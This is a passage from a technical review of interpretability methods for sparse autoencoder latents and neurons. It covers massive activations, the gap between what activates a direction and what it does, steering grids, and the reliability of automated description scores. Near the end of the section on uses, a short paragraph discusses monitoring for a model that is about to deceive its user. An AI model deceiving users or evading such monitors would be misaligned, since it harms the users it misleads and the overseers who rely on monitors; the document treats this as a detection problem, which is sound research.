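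This could affect a list of top examples, because longer vectors have larger dot products. Along a direction of length 1, an ordinary token with a length of 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 has an activation of 30. A token with a length of 2,000 reaches 60 with a similarity of only 0.03. In a space of 768 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.036, positive or negative. A massive token could therefore top the lists for many unrelated directions, much like the unusual sentences that filled many of the lists in the BERT study.

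SAE latents seem to have some protection from massive tokens. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on a massive token help to rebuild the dominant direction, which leaves almost no room for others. Only about 1% of latents in each model contribute substantially to rebuilding it. In Llama, these latents are active almost exclusively at the first position, so their top examples would probably show the openings of unrelated texts. Delisle and Tan studied the importance of latents and the accuracy of reconstruction, so the effect on top examples is an inference from their results. Neurons and steering vectors lack this protection because there is no set limit on how many can be active on a token.

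Leaving out the first token solves the problem in only some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variation from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share remained at 99.7%, because massive activations also occur later in the text.

A more general solution is to exclude tokens with unusually long vectors. For another set of Qwen models, Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed about 0.8% of the activations in the early and middle layers, which suggests that massive tokens are clearly separate from ordinary ones and that the exact cut-off matters little. Ranking by cosine similarity would also remove the effect of length, and would put the ordinary token first in the example above.

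Image networks can have the same problem. In the vision transformer DINOv2, one direction accounted for 96% of the variation between image patches. Earlier research that Delisle and Tan cite found that vision transformers reuse some background patches for internal computation and give them very long vectors. The most active patch in a heatmap may therefore be background, such as empty sky.

Automated descriptions don't reliably expose these artefacts. Delisle and Tan scored descriptions of the 100 most important latents in each SAE by how well the descriptions predicted which excerpts activated the latents. In Qwen 2.5 7B, where many of these latents help to rebuild the dominant direction, the average score was 0.52, barely above chance, compared with 0.79 for random latents. But in Llama 3.1 8B the most important latents scored 0.84, slightly above the random ones. This may be because a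 latent active only at the start of a text is easy to predict, since the excerpt has nothing before the active token. Its description would then score highly for correctly predicting when the latent activates, even though the latent has nothing to do with the topic of the text.

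## Does what activates a direction show what the direction does?

Top-activating examples show which inputs activate a direction most strongly, but not how the direction affects the rest of the network. A neuron has input weights, which determine its activation, and output weights, which determine what it adds to later layers. An SAE latent also has separate input and output vectors. In both cases, only the input side affects which examples rank highest.

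Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on texts about business, and its output weights are (0.1, 0.9). It then adds (0.5, 4.5) to the model's activations. If the model scores possible next words with the vectors (1, 0) for "profit" and (0, 1) for "war", the neuron raises the score for "profit" by 0.5 and the score for "war" by 4.5. Changing the output weights to (0.9, 0.1) would swap these two increases and leave the neuron's top examples the same.

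*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it promotes the concept of war, which suggests that the direction helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a unit that activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, and whose main effect is to produce phrases like "the basis of". A reader might guess this effect from the text that follows "on" in the examples, but not from the highlighted words alone.

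### Describing a direction by its output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a description should cover both what activates a direction and how the direction affects the model's output. People often use descriptions to choose directions for steering, where the effect on the output matters most. Descriptions based on inputs also depend on the dataset and take a lot of compute to produce. They propose two alternatives to input-based descriptions.

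The first, VocabProj, compares the direction with every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the direction's output vector, W is the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before scoring. A language model receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description. Scoring the tokens takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores anything the layers in between do to v.

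The other method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It sets the direction's activation to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records the average change in each token's score. It bases the description on the tokens whose scores change most.

The researchers tested descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. The description passed if the direction's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts while amplifying the direction and two more sets while amplifying random directions. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

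The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The MLP layers contain the neurons.

| Description based on | Gemma 2 latents, residual stream | Gemma 2 latents, MLP layers | Llama 3.1 latents, residual stream | Llama 3.1 Instruct neurons |
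|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, one description from the combined data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

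Top examples did better than either alternative on every input test but usually did worse on the output test. Combining the data helped most in Gemma's residual stream, where it raised both scores by at least 10 percentage points over top examples alone. Some input scores are below 50% because a latent that stays at zero on all ten sentences counts as a failure.

In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results for Llama's residual stream, top examples scored 71.8% on the output test, about the same as TokenChange and well above VocabProj. For those latents, the inputs were often a good guide to the effect. This contradicts the paper's claim that the output-based methods beat top examples on this test for all models and types of direction.

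In the MLP layers, descriptions from top examples did little better than guessing on the output test, but even the methods designed to describe outputs scored only 37% to 46% in these layers. The researchers suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes its directions harder to steer. A low score may therefore mean that the direction's effect was too weak to recognise, even if the description was right.

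They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output description was a broader version of the other. In the remaining 36%, the two covered different things. They described different aspects that made sense together in 23% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%.

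Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a latent. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma latents with no known activating examples and built prompts from the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only the start-of-text marker and one other token, so they don't show that the latents activate on ordinary text. Both output methods depend on the vocabulary, so they may fail for a direction that represents something like position in a text.

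### Swapping activations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL have the effects implied by the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for them. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions. Only 64% of the test phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the phrases that activated their neurons.

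The researchers then tested the effects by swapping activations between prompts. Suppose a neuron represents years, and the model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They would run the prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on that neuron for the year, it should now answer 2001.

The tests covered numbers, verbs, times and places, which together account for 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, the researchers swapped groups of neurons. They chose each group by GPT-4's descriptions and their scores, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts.

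Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones, except in the tasks about numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect.

This is strong evidence against using those descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. But the researchers identified the important neurons well from activations measured directly on the task, so the problem was at least partly in the descriptions. They also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. That could mean no single neuron mattered, or that the others compensated.

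### Why activations alone can't determine the effect

It can also be mathematically impossible to determine a direction's effect from examples. Suppose two networks receive the same activations, each made up of three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and h₃ is zero on every prompt in the dataset. One network outputs h₁ and the other outputs h₁ + 5h₃. Their outputs are identical on every prompt, so no list of examples from this dataset could tell them apart. But adding 1 to h₃ leaves the first network's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5.

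Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this result. If an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they don't vary across the observed prompts, the observations determine neither the size nor the sign of its effect. They recommend estimating the effect from the network itself:

estimated effect = average over prompts of (change to the activations · gradient of the output)

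Computing the gradient (the output's sensitivity to each activation) takes one backward pass through the network per prompt.

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had selected 39 latents whose activations were related to the model's answers. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this altered the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

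They also tested four combinations of model and SAE on eleven tasks. When removing a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's sign correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear prediction from the latent's activations was right in 17% to 35%. The linear prediction did poorly partly because it used activations at the last token only. If a latent was active only earlier in the prompt, the predicted change was zero, which can't have the right sign.

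### Latents for inputs and latents for outputs

The relation between inputs and effects also seems to change with depth. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its output vector most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of one of them after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

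Of 6,800 latents from two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers, and output scores in the last third. Latents in the layers between tended to score low on both.

A latent in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Steering with it had no visible effect until the strength was high, when the model kept repeating "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

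The inputs of the "primary" latent do help to explain its effect, because the model continued as if it had just read "primary". The input description was right, but someone who expected steering to produce the word "primary" would have been wrong. The scores also somewhat exaggerate the division between inputs and outputs. A latent that helps to predict "hair" would naturally activate on the words before it, such as "her long blonde", and its input score would then be zero even though its inputs and output are closely related.

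Steering methods often choose latents by comparing their activations on texts with and without the desired property, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes. Arad and colleagues instead excluded latents with low output scores, and report that this made steering two to three times as effective as in an earlier study. Within their own results, filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

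### Steering grids

People often check a latent's description by steering with the latent at one strength and seeing whether the output matches. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this can miss important behaviour. Their grid varies the steering strength and compares a single latent with a group of latents and with random directions. They ask whether a label based on top examples describes the direction's effect in general, or only the conditions under which it is normally active.

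The main case is a latent in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer", whose top examples contain phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the latent's effect, adding more of the direction should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. The table shows the percentage of replies with disclaimers at each strength, out of 96. It also shows how often a latent labelled "humans creating art" led to words from a philosophical vocabulary.

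| Strength of steering | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer latent: disclaimers | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |
| Art latent: philosophical words | 0 | 9.7 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 91.7 |

The art latent behaved roughly like a simple dial, but steering with the disclaimer latent in either direction reduced disclaimers. At +500, the model also adopted a contemplative voice ("I ponder on the nature of thought"). Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so the new voice may be partly a symptom of the model breaking down.

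A similar latent in Gemma 2 2B is a clearer example. At a strength of −200, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but every reply used that voice, so 61.1% of replies contained both.

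This change also occurred with negative steering. An SAE latent's activation is never negative, so its top examples give no evidence about the effect of subtracting the direction from activations where the latent is already at zero. The result shows that the label is a poor guide to steering in that range, though it may still correctly describe what activates the latent.

Another Qwen latent at first seemed to show the same pattern as the disclaimer latent, but 88.9% of its replies at +1000 were word loops or nonsense. A check of all 50 top-ranked Qwen latents found no further convincing cases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't take this as evidence that such changes are rare, because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style. Their labels also came from a small set of the model's own replies, and a broader corpus might have revealed the second voice.

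The researchers subtracted three Qwen latents, including the disclaimer latent, at a strength of 500. Subtracting each one alone left recipes and instructions intact, but subtracting all three together sometimes left only the structure of a recipe, with meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the activations by about the same amount. Five other groups of three latents never produced these codes in 360 replies, though they damaged the text in other ways.

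Testing one latent alone can miss a role it shares with others. But subtracting three latents also makes a larger total change than subtracting one, which could itself cause more damage. When the total change was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting three latents damaged 5 of 24 replies and subtracting one damaged 3 of 24, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Descriptions from weights

Another approach starts from the weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed WeightLens for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. WeightLens compares a unit's input vector with the model's vector for each token and selects the tokens that score far above the rest. It also finds the earlier units most strongly connected to the unit and adds the tokens from their descriptions. It then runs each token through the model and keeps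 only those that activate the unit. The description can also include tokens that the unit's output vector promotes, but the method doesn't check these.

WeightLens needs neither a corpus nor a language model to write its descriptions. It works only for units that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, which were 58.8% of units in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. For the Gemma units it could describe, new texts based on its descriptions activated the units at least as reliably as texts based on those from top examples. But descriptions from top examples covered more of what activated a unit. When WeightLens found no description for a unit, the one from top examples tended to be poor.

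Using weights therefore removes the dependence on a dataset, but WeightLens still mostly describes what activates a unit. Neither kind of description predicted the effects of steering well. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since other parts of the model can often make up for a change to one unit. They suggest intervening on groups of units instead.

### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

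If the inputs that activate a latent were a reliable guide to its effects, SAEs with better descriptions should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) by training 90 SAEs on three language models. They measured interpretability by how well descriptions of the latents predicted which texts activated them. They measured steering by having a language model rate whether the output expressed the intended concept, read fluently and followed instructions.

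The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability score and its usefulness for steering was 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and close to zero or negative among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This at least doubled the average steering score in all three models. The percentage improvement had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.07). They take this to mean that interpretability and usefulness diverge more among the latents that are best for steering. But an SAE that starts with a high score has less room for a large percentage gain. A more direct test would correlate interpretability with the steering scores after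 selection.

The study also compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a well-described latent is better for steering than a poorly described one in the same SAE.

### What different uses require

Knowing what activates a direction is useful even if it doesn't predict the effects of steering. For example, someone who wants to flag texts about explosives needs a latent that is active on those texts and inactive on others, whether or not amplifying it would make the model write about explosives.

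In some systems, what activates a direction also matches what the direction does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) changed traffic lights from green to red and added stop signs or pedestrians to images. It reports that latents that responded strongly to these changes also tended to change braking as expected when amplified. These were among the most responsive latents, so the result may not hold for typical ones. Input and action are also closely connected in driving, because a red light usually means that the car should brake.

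Steering is also an imperfect test of a direction's role. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers each latent by plus and minus twice its highest activation in a corpus, because activation statistics show only correlations. This reveals causal effects, but at activations the model may never reach by itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that steering along random directions could also reduce the variety of the text by a third, so some effects may come from the disturbance rather than the chosen direction. Standard checks for repeated words missed some cases where variety had fallen to about a third of normal.

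Removing a direction's ordinary activation gives better evidence of its normal role, although other directions may compensate for the removal. The evidence needed depends on how the interpretation will be used.

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Flagging a topic in text | Activations on new texts, including similar texts without the topic |
| Steering | Outputs at several strengths, with random directions for comparison and a check that the text is still coherent |
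| Removing a behaviour | The effect of removing the direction, alone and with related ones, on that behaviour and on unrelated tasks |
| Explaining a particular output | The effect of changing the direction's activation on that prompt |

Knowing which inputs activate a latent may not be enough for monitoring that aims to predict what a model will do. If a latent's top examples are about deception, it may activate because the user mentioned deception or because the model is about to deceive the user. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the latent's activation in conversations where the model goes on to deceive with its activation in conversations that only discuss deception.

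## Can scores tell a sound description from a chance one?

A language model can write a plausible description of examples even when they share nothing important. Description scores are meant to catch this by measuring how well a description predicts which texts activate the direction. Researchers use the scores to discard poor descriptions and to compare SAEs. For both purposes, a description that fits only by chance should score low, and repeated measurements should give similar results.

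### How the scores work

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared four common scores. In each, a second language model acts as a judge and receives the description and some texts, but not the activations.

In **simulation**, the judge predicts how strongly each token activates the latent, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

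For **detection**, the judge reads whole texts and decides which ones fit the description. Suppose a test has ten texts that activate a latent and ten random texts that don't, and the description is "cooking". The judge accepts eight of the activating texts and one of the others. There are 100 ways to pair an activating text with a non-activating one:

- In 8 × 9 = 72 pairs, the judge accepts only the activating text.
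- In 2 × 1 = 2 pairs, the judge accepts only the non-activating text.
- In the other 26 pairs, the judge gives both texts the same answer, which counts as half.

The score is (72 + 13) / 100 = 0.85, and guessing would give 0.5. PRISM uses the same AUC measure but applies it to the activations instead of the judge's answers.

In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. Paulo and colleagues point out that a description can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection if it names the right tokens but not the right context. Suppose a latent activates on "the" in legal contracts, and the description is just "the word 'the'". The judge can easily tell correct marks from incorrect ones. But nearly every English text contains "the", so the judge accepts all the texts in the detection test, and the score is 0.5.

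For **purity**, a score from Puri and colleagues, the judge rates how clearly each text expresses the concept: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. The researchers drop the texts rated 1 and rank the rest by their real activation. For each text rated 2, they calculate the share of texts up to and including that one that are rated 2. Purity is the average of these shares. If the ranked texts are rated 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is 0.92.

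### How a description that is too broad can score well

Suppose a latent responds only to tennis, and one text in 50 is about a sport. The table compares a correct description with one that is too broad, using two sets of non-activating texts. It assumes the judge makes no mistakes.

| Description | Score with ten random texts | Score with ten texts about other sports |
|---|---|---|
| "Tennis" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
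| "Sport" | Usually 1.00 | 0.50 |

There is an 82% chance that none of the ten random texts is about sport, in which case the test can't distinguish the description "sport" from "tennis". Yet if one text in 1,000 is about tennis, only 5% of the texts that fit "sport" would activate the latent.

Taking the activating texts from the top of the range makes the test even easier. If a latent has an activation of 9 on tennis, 3 on badminton and 0 on football, comparing the strongest texts with random ones leaves out the cases that the description "sport" gets wrong. A description that is too narrow, such as "tennis", can also score well because the test leaves out the weaker examples it would miss. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that mixing top and random texts introduces bias. Researchers accept this bias because running simulation on hundreds of texts per latent would take a lot of compute.

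Choosing every test text at random has a different problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random tokens has roughly a 90% chance of containing neither. A judge that always answers "inactive" would then be right on every token, whatever the description.

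Their alternative, DAME, gives the judge three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation, to put in order. Guessing succeeds one time in six. They tested it on 80 invented latents, each with a correct description and one that swapped the high and medium levels. DAME scored the correct description higher in all 80 cases. A score based on predicted strength did so in 67 cases, and scores based on yes-or-no answers did so in at most 22. The yes-or-no tests did badly because both descriptions predicted activation on the same texts.

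### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it makes a useful control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied this control to the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three random versions:

- In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and spread of each original set of weights.
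- Another version was the same but kept the trained vectors for the tokens.
- The third used the model's weights from before training began.

As a control that should fail, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a word had a different vector each time it appeared.

They scored the descriptions of 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The difference was clearer in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. *Towards Monosemanticity* had likewise found that scores differed between trained and random single-layer models.

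The paper offers two possible explanations. Language may already consist of many sparse features, which random networks preserve. Multiplying a sparse sum of feature directions by a random matrix gives another sparse sum, with different directions. Alternatively, random networks may create or strengthen sparse structure. When the researchers passed ordinary word vectors through a small random network, an SAE could rebuild the outputs more accurately than the original vectors at the same sparsity. They found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them.

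Neither explanation implies that the descriptions are wrong. A random network can assign the word "river" the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can find a latent that responds to that word. "The word 'river'" is a correct description of this latent and deserves a high score. A high score shows only that the description predicts the activations, which can be true even if the network has learned nothing.

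The measure that did separate the networks was how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is divided equally among eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise like this, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. But entropy was also consistently high in the control that used noise, so a high value is a good sign only when the description also scores well.

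### Random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They scored descriptions and also compared these SAEs with ordinary ones on tests that don't use descriptions.

One test picked the single latent that best predicted a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. At one sparsity setting, SAEs with fixed random output vectors matched the 0.70 accuracy of trained ones, and those with random input vectors reached 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since some of the tens of thousands available will match a property by chance.

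Other tests separated the SAEs better. In one comparison, the trained SAE accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations. The SAE whose output vectors had to stay near their random starting values accounted for 79%, and those with fixed random input or output vectors accounted for about 60%. The paper's conclusion that random baselines match trained SAEs therefore holds mainly for the 79% baseline, which could still learn a good deal.

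The researchers also built artificial data with 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

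### How much the score depends on the procedure

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the same latents would get the same scores if the procedure changed. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland, with 100 to 267 latents in each experiment. They varied four things:

- the corpus: the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), web pages, Wikipedia or computer code
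- the draw: five random samples of ten texts from a latent's 100 strongest
- the describing model: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original description and three paraphrases

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variation between latents / (variation between latents + variation within each latent)

Suppose three latents score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one draw. If they get the same scores on the next draw, all the variation is between latents and the ICC is 1. If they instead score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, all three average 0.6, so a high score on one draw doesn't reflect a lasting difference between latents. Estimates of the ICC can fall slightly below zero when there is no agreement. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

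The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

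Rewording a description made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, as it should. In Pythia, about nine of the top ten latents for detection stayed the same after paraphrasing. Detection was the most stable score overall, although fuzzing agreed better between draws. Simulation and purity scores did not agree between draws at all. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as random lists would.

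One Pythia latent had nearly identical descriptions on all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test texts, not the descriptions.

The average scores suggest an additional cause.

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
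| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Each average covers more than 150 latents, so luck with individual texts should mostly cancel out, and it shouldn't make the scores of two unrelated models rise and fall together. Something about each draw seems to have shifted all the scores at once, perhaps a random seed that arranged the tests in the same way for both models. The ICC for draws counts such a shift as disagreement, but a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that removing it would raise the ICC for Pythia to only about 0.1.

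Other features of the experiment may have made the scores less stable than they would be in other experiments. Each corpus had only 10,000 texts of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, and nearly half the latents had fewer than ten activating texts in the Pile sample. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, so the test barely worked and there was little real difference between latents to measure. In the draw experiment, detection scores typically differed between latents by only about 0.05, which is how much a score changes when the judge changes its answer on one text.

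### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE architectures under one fixed procedure, then estimated how much the procedure and the SAEs each contributed to the variation in scores. The figures are percentages, again with Pythia first.

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
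| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Describing model | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The four pipeline choices together contribute far more than architecture for every score in both models. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for a few of these contributions, such as 59% for draws in simulation.) Detection in Apertus is the only case where architecture contributes more than some individual pipeline choices. Its 15% share there is larger than those of the describing model and the wording, but smaller than those of the corpus and the draw.

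Even that exception may be due to the procedure. In the architecture experiment, the BatchTopK SAE for Apertus had an average detection score of 0.70, while the other two had 0.62. But in the experiment on describing models, the same BatchTopK SAE scored 0.62 with what appear to be the same settings. If its two scores had come from different papers, a reader would probably have attributed the difference to architecture.

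These percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. The corpora ranged from Wikipedia to computer code, while all three architectures were established designs that learn sparse features. Including an SAE with random input vectors would probably have increased architecture's share.

### Noise or a real difference between corpora

Low agreement between corpora isn't necessarily a fault in the score. A latent for medical terms may have a clear meaning on Wikipedia and very few good examples in computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this but argue that it can't explain why agreement was also poor between the Pile and ordinary web pages.

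Repeating the draw within each corpus would separate the two causes. Here are invented detection scores for two latents.

| Latent | Three draws from Wikipedia | Three draws from code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.55, 0.65 |
| B | 0.80, 0.78, 0.82 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 |

Latent A's scores vary as much within a corpus as between the two, so the differences are probably noise. Latent B's scores are steady within each corpus and much higher on Wikipedia, so its description does work better there. Because Van der Ben and colleagues varied corpus and draw in separate experiments, it is difficult to tell how much of the corpus effect is a real difference like latent B's rather than noise.

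Stable scores can also hide a change of meaning. One Apertus latent got these descriptions and simulation scores:

| Corpus | Description, shortened | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Headings, titles or introductory sections | 0.68 |
| Web pages | Physical properties or processes of objects | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements or beliefs | 0.82 |
| Code | Assembly language code | 0.82 |

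The paper presents this latent as an example of stability because its scores hardly changed. But anyone trying to learn what the latent represents has the same problem as with neuron 221 in BERT, because four different themes each scored well in the corpus they came from. Measuring the similarity between the descriptions didn't reveal the problem either, since their average similarity was 0.84 out of 1, about the same as for other latents.

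### Where scores and experts disagree

A low score can mean that the describing model missed a pattern or that there was no pattern to find. *DECODE* presents a tool that helps people tell these cases apart. It shows a latent's examples alongside descriptions from three language models and gives three scores for each description: detection, fuzzing and an embedding score. The embedding score measures whether a description is closer in meaning to the activating texts than to other texts.

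Three interpretability researchers used the tool on an SAE with 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours sorting latents into five categories:

- well explained
- descriptions that missed a pattern in the wording
- descriptions that missed a pattern in the context
- noisy, with no coherent pattern
- split arbitrarily, so that two latents divide one concept without a sensible boundary

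Each of the three experts gave a final category to between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and software extended their judgments to the rest. In all three sets of results, about half the latents were well explained and nearly half were noisy. If that is right, better prompts for the describing model would fix only a small share of the failures.

To compare the experts with scores alone, one of the paper's authors labelled 233 latents with help from a language model. The comparison used macro-F1, which combines the share of a category's members that a method finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category, then averages over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

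| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rules based on default cut-offs | 0.36 |
| One expert, with software extending the labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert, only the latents labelled by hand | 0.60–0.65 |

The rules correctly identified only 10% of the noisy latents and classified 58% as well explained. Individual experts using the software identified 67% to 87% of the noisy latents, but they found 55% to 75% of the latents that really were well explained, compared with 84% for the rules.

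The author's labels are one person's judgment, not ground truth, and the tool selected many ambiguous latents by design. The rules also look lenient, because a latent could pass with an average score of 0.35, although chance is 0.5 for each score. A stricter cut-off might have caught more noisy latents. It is clearer that reading the examples helped much more than extending a few judgments automatically. The software's labels, scored separately, reached only 0.23 to 0.29.

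Some failures don't show up in any score for a single latent. One latent activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. "References to 'state'" correctly describes the second latent and should score well. Someone has to compare the two latents to see that the boundary between them is arbitrary.

### Averages that hide the most active latents

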